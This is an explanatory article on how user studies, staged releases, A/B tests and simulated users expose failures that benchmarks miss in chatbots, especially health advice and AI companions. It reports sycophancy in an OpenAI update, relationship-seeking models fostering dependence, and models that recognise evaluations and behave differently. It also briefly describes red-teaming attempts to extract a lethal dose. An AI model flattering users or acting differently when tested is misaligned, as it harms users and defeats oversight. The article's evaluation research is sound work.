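# User studies, staged releases and engagement data as ways to find failures in language systems

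## What benchmarks miss and how people enter the testing of a language system

User-based testing looks for faults in chatbots and other language systems by watching people use them. A language system is a product, such as ChatGPT, built around a language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, and so can answer questions or hold a conversation. Developers can test a model without users by sending it prompts and scoring its responses. This is quick and cheap, but it misses some failure modes, which are recurring ways a system goes wrong.

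### The main methods

Suppose a company wants to release a health chatbot to the public. It would probably start with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with automatic scoring and no human user. For example, the company could give the chatbot a thousand questions from medical licensing exams and count the correct answers. It might then use red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave. A tester might pose as a nurse and try to get the chatbot to reveal a lethal dose. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, red teamers can adapt their attacks to the system. But a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that results depend heavily on who is on the team and what instructions they have.

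A controlled user study, unlike either of these methods, needs patients or people to stand in for them. The company recruits people and has them use the system under conditions that the researcher sets. For example, three hundred volunteers each read a description of an illness, consult the chatbot and decide whether to see a doctor. If the researcher randomly assigns each volunteer to either the chatbot or an ordinary search engine, the study is a randomised trial, and the researcher can attribute a difference in their decisions to the chatbot.

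Other methods use the product's own customers. In a staged release the company gives the chatbot to successively larger groups, say one clinic, then one city, then the country, and leaves time between stages to look for problems. An A/B test is a live experiment that splits users at random between two versions, such as one chatbot that asks follow-up questions and one that answers straight away. Both usually rely on engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a system or approve of it. For the health chatbot, one would be the share of users who return within a week. (Someone who is getting worse may return too.)

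The US standards agency, NIST (2025), tried several of these methods side by side in a pilot called ARIA, and its instructions to testers show how the methods differ. For a meal-planning application, the benchmark-style part, which NIST calls model testing, used a script. Testers requested a Fourth of July recipe for hamburgers and hot dogs, then one that allowed for a nut allergy, then one suitable for a coeliac patient. NIST told red teamers to "break" the application's guardrails, for instance by getting it to put a forbidden ingredient in a recipe. In field testing, a third group used the application in ordinary, non-adversarial ways in realistic settings. They planned a meal around their own diets, chatted until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. It included a question about how likely they were to cook the meal, which has no equivalent in the scripted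 test because nobody there is planning a meal to eat.

### Why a model can pass its tests and still fail people

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for involving people in testing. It distinguishes static evaluations, which judge fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, from interactive ones, which follow an exchange over many turns and record how the model adapts and how the user changes. A study in which people rate single replies is still static. A test with a simulated user, played by a language model, can count as interactive if researchers have checked its findings against effects on real people. According to the paper, most safety evaluations are static, and those that run over several turns or involve human subjects are often red-teaming exercises that assume a malicious user. Harm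 to users who have no malicious intent therefore goes largely untested.

One reason for the gap is that harm can arise from the exchange without showing in any single reply. A health chatbot may be able to give the right answer, but the person asking may leave out a symptom or overlook the correct suggestion. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, against fewer than 34.5% for people using those same models. Manipulation also depends on both sides of the exchange. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it takes two parties, and on that view testing the model alone is not enough. A reply can be full of manipulative phrases without influencing its reader. Ibrahim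 and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Counting manipulative sentences in a model's output does not measure whether anyone then made a worse decision.

Benchmarks also miss some failures that do not depend on what a person leaves out or chooses to believe. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. The report infers that some harms surface only during deployment, which goes a little far for this example. A reply that endorses a conspiracy theory is wrong on its face, so a benchmark with the right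 prompts could catch it. More prompts will not help much with failures that do depend on what a person omits or believes.

Harm can also build up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes standard safety tests, but the system could still shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence in a worrying way, and a test of single replies would miss this. They suggest several ways this might happen. Small biases may compound, as when a recruiter sees the same slight slant in hundreds of answers. Empathy that is harmless once may lead to an unhealthy attachment when repeated. Some behaviour, such as a model expressing human-like desires, appears only after a few turns of conversation.

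The student is hypothetical, but there is now some evidence for the effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, emotional conversations also deepened attachment, and the effects grew over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. This second study is weaker evidence about causes, because a bad year could lead someone both to use a companion app and to see less of their friends. With only two measurements, it would be hard to distinguish that from an effect of the app.

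The safety of an answer also depends on who is asking. Advice to try fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious one for somebody with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model then rated the safety of each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile in view. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers fell from 5, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". For clients of low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6, so the drop was not simply a result of adding a profile.

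The gap did not fully close even when the question included the kind of circumstances that real users mention. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to the question, choosing either the facts that users said they would be most likely to disclose or the ones that professionals thought most relevant to safety.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied real users instead of invented clients. In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 1,252 people donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. The judge, again a language model, scored each reply first on its own and then against a profile drawn from the same person's earlier conversations. Adding the profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked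 safe in isolation were rated unsafe for the particular person asking. Ratings changed most for fitness, which went from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest.

The two results support each other less than they seem to, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took their scoring scale from Kempermann and colleagues, and neither team had clinicians grade the replies at scale. The scores are ratings of risk and don't measure what happened to anyone afterwards. The profiles also contain what ChatGPT could in principle have known about a user, which may be more than it had available at the time. Despite these limits, the results still show the direction of the error. A judge who knows nothing about the user in effect assumes an average one, and so overrates the safety of advice to the people it could harm most.

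### One developer's review process

How much of this a developer notices depends on its pre-launch checks. OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives an unusually detailed list of the checks the company used to review updates to the models in ChatGPT.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations on a candidate model. These were benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users. Internal experts then did spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks". They spent a good deal of time talking to the model, hoping to notice things that automatic tests and A/B tests might miss. These experts were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, and the company was open about relying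 partly on their taste and judgement.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user, but also covered the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. It checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had internal and external red teamers test those models and risky new product features.

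OpenAI gave a model to a small share of real users in an A/B test only if it had passed the safety checks and looked like an improvement. The company then compared versions using aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use.

So the public came in last, and the company mainly learned whether they liked the model. Suppose the imaginary health chatbot went through the same sequence, and one of its future users has an eating disorder and wants a fasting plan. None of the exam questions describe anyone like her, the experts may never think to play her part, and the red team focuses on people who want to do damage. If she is in the A/B test and gets her plan, she may well give it a thumbs up. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that had passed through this process, then began to withdraw it three days later for sycophancy,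 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

More pre-release tests would help with some of this, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that models increasingly recognise certain tasks as evaluations and may behave differently in them than in real use.

### Four questions to put to the evidence

In its plans for ARIA, NIST proposed that field testing, run alongside model testing and red teaming, could reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. Those three questions are useful to ask about any failure, along with what causes it, and the four need different evidence. Suppose someone suspects that the health chatbot reassures people who should be in hospital.

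One well-documented conversation is enough to show that a failure exists, and it hardly matters whether a red teamer, a volunteer or a customer produced it. But we can't fully rule out a failure by collecting transcripts without it, however many we have.

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or turns in which a behaviour occurs. A red team's success rate does not measure it, because the testers were trying to produce the behaviour. The estimate also depends heavily on which of these is counted. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated roughly one health conversation in five as high-risk. In the same conversations, between 51.6% and 61.7% of users, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk response. These users were people on a crowdwork platform who agreed to share their histories for pay, and nobody knows how closely they resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

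If heavy users of a chatbot reach hospital later than other people, the chatbot might be delaying them, or people who dislike hospitals might prefer chatbots. Usage records alone, even millions of them, cannot easily separate these explanations. A randomised trial or an A/B test can, because it assigns versions of the chatbot by chance, but only if it measures when people reach hospital. An A/B test that records only thumbs ratings can show whether a change to the chatbot affected those ratings, but not whether it delayed care.

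Finding out whom a failure hurts requires some knowledge of who the users are, because the average result can look fine while a small group does badly. That knowledge is often missing. Companies that run chatbots tend to publish aggregate figures without demographics, and a benchmark has no users. The person hurt may also not be a user. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of an employer who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The employer may be satisfied with the product, and the rejected applicant never appears in the product's data.

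## Laboratory studies in which people use a model to do a task

In a laboratory study, researchers give people a task and randomly assign some of them to do it with a chatbot. Despite the name, most participants take part at home, using a web browser. The researchers know what each person is trying to do and what the right answer is, and they can read everything the person typed.

### How the Oxford medical trial worked

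The Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues shows how researchers build such a study. Three doctors first wrote ten patient scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on what each patient should do, choosing from a five-point scale: self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The description also includes his degree in electrical engineering and his family's medical history, so the participant has to work out which details matter. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

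The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Beating a control group with no help would have been easier for a chatbot, but would have shown little about its value to people who can already look things up.

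Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 answers per group. Participants chose a level of care and listed the conditions that had led them to it. The level of care counted as correct if it matched the doctors' choice, and the list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key. Bean and colleagues had published this design and their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards. They later added a test of the models alone, giving each one the full text of every scenario 60 times.

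### What the participants got wrong

The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using them did so at most 34.5% of the time. The users also did significantly worse than the control group, which the abstract understates by describing them as "no better than the control group". The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the users', which works out to a success rate of a little under half. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions.

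The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how well they judged what the patient should do. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases. Most people in every group chose the wrong level, and they tended to underestimate the urgency.

Choosing the right care arguably matters more than naming the condition. The student with the headache doesn't need to know the term "subarachnoid haemorrhage", a bleed around the brain, as long as he gets emergency help. The models alone scored only 56.3% on choice of care, so the score had less room to fall when people used them. The headline fall from 95% to 35% in identifying conditions therefore makes the damage look larger than it was for the decision people had to make. The scoring may also have added to that fall. One correct condition was enough, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so a model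 that listed more had more chances to include a correct one.

The results for each model show how little its own score says about a conversation with it:

| Model | Names a relevant condition, working alone | Names one in conversation with a participant | Chooses the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

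Llama 3 had a nearly perfect score for naming conditions on its own, but in conversation it did no better than the others.

Technical faults and dropouts probably don't explain the results. The team replaced 98 people who got no reply from the chatbots, which if anything made the chatbots look better. Another 101 people quit partway through, in similar numbers from each group.

### Where the conversations broke down

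Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the models mentioned and found a relevant one in roughly seven out of ten, well below the models' scores when given the full text. Participants then gave a relevant condition in only about a third of their final answers, so about half of the models' correct suggestions were left out.

The chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Participants did not simply ignore the chatbot, but they did little better than someone picking from its suggestions at random. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct.

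To see why, the researchers closely read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16 conversations, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little room to suggest anything else. One participant seems to have deliberately held back details to test whether the model's suggestions fitted them.

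The models made their own mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single word that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In the most alarming example, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

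Thirty transcripts are enough to show that these things happen, but they give only a rough idea of how often. The trial varied which tool people used but not how much they told it, so it cannot prove that missing symptoms led to the wrong answers. A follow-up could test this by having half the participants paste in the whole description.

There is some indirect evidence that a user's knowledge matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model found the diagnosis and nobody in the control group did. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise an implausible suggestion. But the comparison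 is only suggestive, because the cases were different from those in the Oxford study and the controls had much more room to improve on a rare disease than on a common complaint.

### The same problem with exam questions

Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores could predict these failures and found that a model's scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people who had used it. They took the exam questions from MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, and selected 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

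Those exam questions and scenarios were different tasks, whereas *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave the same questions to people, to models and to the two together. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a benchmark whose scores developers often quote when they release a model. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some had to attempt each question before they could open the chat, while others could open it straight away. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for every correct answer. The study and its pilots produced 7,336 conversations.

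The size of the gap depended on how the researchers tested the model alone. A common method, which makes the model reply with a single letter, gave scores that differed from those of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model write a normal answer and extracted its choice from the text, the average difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the apparent gap came from an artificial test format, which a developer can fix without recruiting participants.

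The remaining half is harder to predict because it varied with the model. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as the model alone. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to two opposing effects. People leave out parts of a question, which makes it more ambiguous, but they also catch some of the model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes to catch.

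On their own, the two models differed by 25 percentage points. The difference shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among those who first tried the question themselves. Testing models with users can therefore change which product looks worth paying for.

The model's own accuracy also poorly predicted which questions its users would get right. The correlation between the two across questions was about 0.45. If people had simply reproduced the model's performance, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94, rather than a perfect 1, because of chance variation. When Chang and colleagues predicted joint accuracy from both how people did alone and how the model did alone, the correlation was still only 0.55 to 0.63.

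### Simulated users as stand-ins

Time is a bigger obstacle to these studies than paying participants. The Oxford trial paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, but the team also ran three pilots, obtained ethical approval and spent nearly eight weeks collecting data. A developer who changes the model would have to collect the data again. A simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations in a day and repeat them with every new version.

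Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of chatbot and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. The scenarios in which simulated patients failed to name a relevant condition bore no relation to those in which people failed.

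*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, this time in shopping. It used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to do things like return an order. An agent is a model that can act through software, in this case by changing a shop's records. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could gain almost nine percentage points by choosing a different simulated customer.

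The team then took 18 of the tasks, sorted into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, which it had failed every time in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts. The average gap between simulated and human success rates over the six levels, weighted by the number of attempts people made at each, was 15.1 percentage points.

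I would expect part of this gap to be luck.

The hardest group consists of tasks that failed five times out of five. Some will have failed by chance and would have improved on any second attempt, with or without people. The overall averages are also fairly close, at 45.2% with American participants and 50% in simulation, the latter a result of how the team chose the tasks. A simulated user may therefore give a passable average and still mislead a developer about which tasks are going wrong.

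Testing only with simulated customers may also hide which customers have trouble. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 participants. The difference by dialect remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Researchers cannot assign dialect at random, so another difference between the groups could still explain it. The simulated customer predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap between simulated and real results of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

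One reason for these errors is that simulated users are too easy to deal with. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulators running on ordinary chat models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also shared more about themselves, expressed more joy and gave much more positive feedback. A chatbot that fails when people leave out information will therefore seem to work well when tested with them.

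Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flipping the Dialogue* that chat models simulate users poorly because developers train them to write complete, well-organised replies, and the models still write this way when they play a user. In their tests, models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. They trained a model called UserLM on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations. In coding and maths conversations, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM replaced a simulated user based on GPT-4o.

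A lower score is not necessarily more accurate. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, UserLM wrote only 90 words per conversation, with a much narrower vocabulary than real users, so the scores it produces may be too low. Researchers need results from people on the same tasks to check this. Chang and colleagues had such results and used some of the people's conversations to train a simulated user. The training raised the correlation with people's accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions that were not in the training data. This method can extend a user study, but it needs conversations from that study for training.

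It is also hard to tell when a simulated user has gone wrong. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent. They then checked whether existing ways of scoring simulators gave the faulty versions lower marks. None of the four earlier scoring suites caught more than six faults, and one caught none. The team's own suite caught all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team also chose the faults.

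They then compared six user simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, games, designs and similar projects. None was best at everything. One simulator ranked nine agents most like real users did, agreeing with them on about five of every six pairs, but other simulators behaved more like people. In one session, the user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, and another supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", though a real user would presumably have noticed that the second included no logo.

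Simulated users are more useful when the aim is to find out whether a failure can occur at all. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a large project of this kind, covering 809 good and bad behaviours, such as recommending professional help or encouraging emotional dependence. For each behaviour, a language model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A simulated user then played out each version with ten models, producing 48,540 conversations, and another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

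The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. Some failures appeared only after several turns. One model began by asking a student for ideas but eventually supplied a thesis, an outline and the complete essay.

These percentages come from conversations in which a simulated user had a hidden goal of drawing out the failure. Expert reviewers judged that 70.9% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab warns that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or measure its effect on people. The essay shows that a model will do a student's work under pressure, but not how many students ask it to or whether they learn less.

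The project's checks on its own methods are fairly thorough but leave a gap. Experts rated 81.4% of sampled conversations as realistic, but they read them one at a time. Liu and colleagues criticise this method because a conversation can look natural while the whole set is too wordy or too cheerful. An outside panel's majority verdict matched the automatic judge in 83.3% of cases, though on some behaviours the panel's members agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. For those behaviours, the definition may be a bigger problem than the simulated user.

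### Raters who do not know the user

Another way to use fewer participants is to have someone outside the conversation grade the advice, but an outside rater may know nothing about the person who asked. Kempermann and colleagues found that safety ratings fell once their judge had a vulnerable client's profile.

For health advice, clients of medium vulnerability also scored about a point lower than the generic user. Putting five facts about highly vulnerable clients into the question closed about half of their two-point gap.

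It made little difference whether those facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they would disclose. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five were the same on both lists. But these users were ranking categories such as age and income in a survey, and the Oxford transcripts suggest that people doing a task can leave out a good deal.

The judge was OpenAI's o3, and its scores may partly reflect how a language model responds to a profile that explicitly describes someone's troubles, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A study that recruits people to compare anonymous replies will have the same blind spot as one that uses an automatic rater.

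### Invented patients and old models

Real participants remove some of these problems, but in most laboratory studies they are still acting. The Oxford participants, for example, had no headache. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. They had a complete written description to draw on, which a sick person does not, and many still left parts of it out. But someone in real pain can answer a follow-up question that the description doesn't cover, and has a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully. Fear could make that person more or less thorough.

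Pay matters for similar reasons. Someone who receives £2.25 for working through two scenarios may want to finish quickly, and a bonus of ten cents per answer, as in *ChatBench*, motivates people much less than caring about the result would. Weak incentives affect absolute scores more than comparisons with the control group, which had the same incentives. They could still distort a comparison if a chatbot takes more effort to use well than a search engine does.

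The Oxford figure of 34.5% is not an estimate of prevalence, because three doctors chose the ten scenarios and nobody knows how closely they match the questions people bring to chatbots. The scenarios covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare ones. A single sitting is also too short to observe habits or attachments that form over weeks, which need longer trials.

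Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, argued in an Oxford Internet Institute announcement that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The demand is fair, but drug trials follow patients who have the disease, and chatbot studies of that kind have barely begun. In one, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026), but there was no comparison group.

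The most common objection to the Oxford trial is that its models are old. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and developers had released several generations of stronger models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them will. One of the paper's authors replies to the objection in *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, that studies of newer systems on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

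The evidence for that reply is weaker than it sounds. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases, each with a level of urgency that doctors had agreed on. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. This shows that a newer system can give bad advice from a written case, but no members of the public took part, so the test doesn't show whether people use good advice when they get it.

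*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the ChatGPT Health test, disputes even that finding. The title of an earlier version blamed the format and "not model capability". The change to "not only" seems sensible given *ChatBench*, where changing the answer format removed only about half of the gap between models and their users.

An example in *CARE-Bench* is closer to what went wrong in Oxford. In May 2026 its researchers typed "I feel dizzy" into ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5.5. The reply contained relevant medical information, but the model needed more information before it could advise, and it put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might not read that far. This was one conversation in which researchers played the patient, so it shows only that a much newer model can still leave important questions until the end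 of a reply.

Someone would have to repeat the Oxford design with current models and ordinary people to settle the question. A larger, similar trial has taken place in China, though with models from 2025. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025) lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. They planned to compare people's answers with their own first guesses, with DeepSeek's answers alone and with doctors' decisions. The comparison with first guesses is useful because it would show whether people abandon correct answers after using a chatbot. The team does not appear to have published its results yet.

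## Experiments that follow users for weeks

Dependence on a chatbot involves wanting it more, or finding it harder to give up, after using it for a while, so researchers have to measure it more than once. The same goes for isolation and for opinions that shift through many small nudges.

### What changes between the first session and the twentieth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* shows how results from a single session can mislead. Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who had a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks and rated each one from 0 to 100.

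In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Over the same weeks, people reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this rose faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the model. So people were growing more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less. Developers typically train models on ratings of single conversations, and a developer who relied on such ratings here would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions a month later.

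Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later. Talking once to a warm version had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship in future, whereas four weeks with one raised that wish by 5.8 points. After a month, people who had talked to a warm version were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, although nobody had argued about this with them. A single conversation had no such effect. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between warm and cold versions.

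The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and their attachment had gone up or down. Attachment rose while liking fell in 23.0% of them, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. That figure means little on its own, because random drift in the ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible combinations. The difference between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional conversations.

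### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. OpenAI's red teamers had raised concerns about people becoming attached to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the company analysed real ChatGPT traffic alongside the trial.

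The researchers varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended, where participants chose the topic). They combined each mode with each type of conversation, making nine groups of about 109 people. This crossed design uses participants efficiently because a comparison of voice with text can draw on people from all three types of conversation.

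The trial used questionnaires to measure loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The last two are easy to confuse, but someone could feel attached to a chatbot without their use disrupting the rest of their life, or use it compulsively without feeling attached.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded among people who used them a lot. However, the effects of mode and topic were significant in a simple regression but not in a mixed model, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.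 The revision seems right, because three modes, three types of conversation and four outcomes allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

Both versions found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues first converted time to standard deviations, so each coefficient gives the difference in questionnaire points between people whose use differed by one standard deviation, not by one minute. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, close to the five minutes that the researchers had asked for.

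### Why the link with heavy use is only a correlation

The researchers randomly assigned each participant's mode and topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Suppose a participant's partner leaves her in the second week. By the end of the month she is lonelier and has spent more evenings talking to ChatGPT. Her data would look just like those of someone whom ChatGPT had made lonely. Adjusting for initial loneliness does not solve this, because she was not lonely at the start.

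The link between time spent with a chatbot and dependence or problematic use is also partly a matter of definition, because someone who is emotionally dependent on one will tend to use it more. In the revised paper, people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it. This finding is similarly hard to interpret, because trust could lead to dependence, but people may also come to trust something they already depend on.

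To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers could pay a random half of the participants to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for an hour. An ethics board might object if the researchers suspected that an hour was harmful. Asking a random half of existing heavy users to cut down for a month would be easier to defend.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could compare voice with text but could not measure the effect of using ChatGPT at all. If four weeks of use had made all nine groups lonelier by the same amount, the comparisons between groups would have shown no effect. The researchers could look at how loneliness changed over the month, but they could not tell whether any change came from the chatbot, the time of year or being in a study.

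### Replika against word games

A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games made a good comparison because they also involve sitting alone and typing words into an app. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and they did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

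The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects people thought the task had on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant by day 21.

This is weak evidence that companion chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Only 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group finished. With groups of that size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for three weeks of ten-minute chats. It could easily miss a smaller difference.

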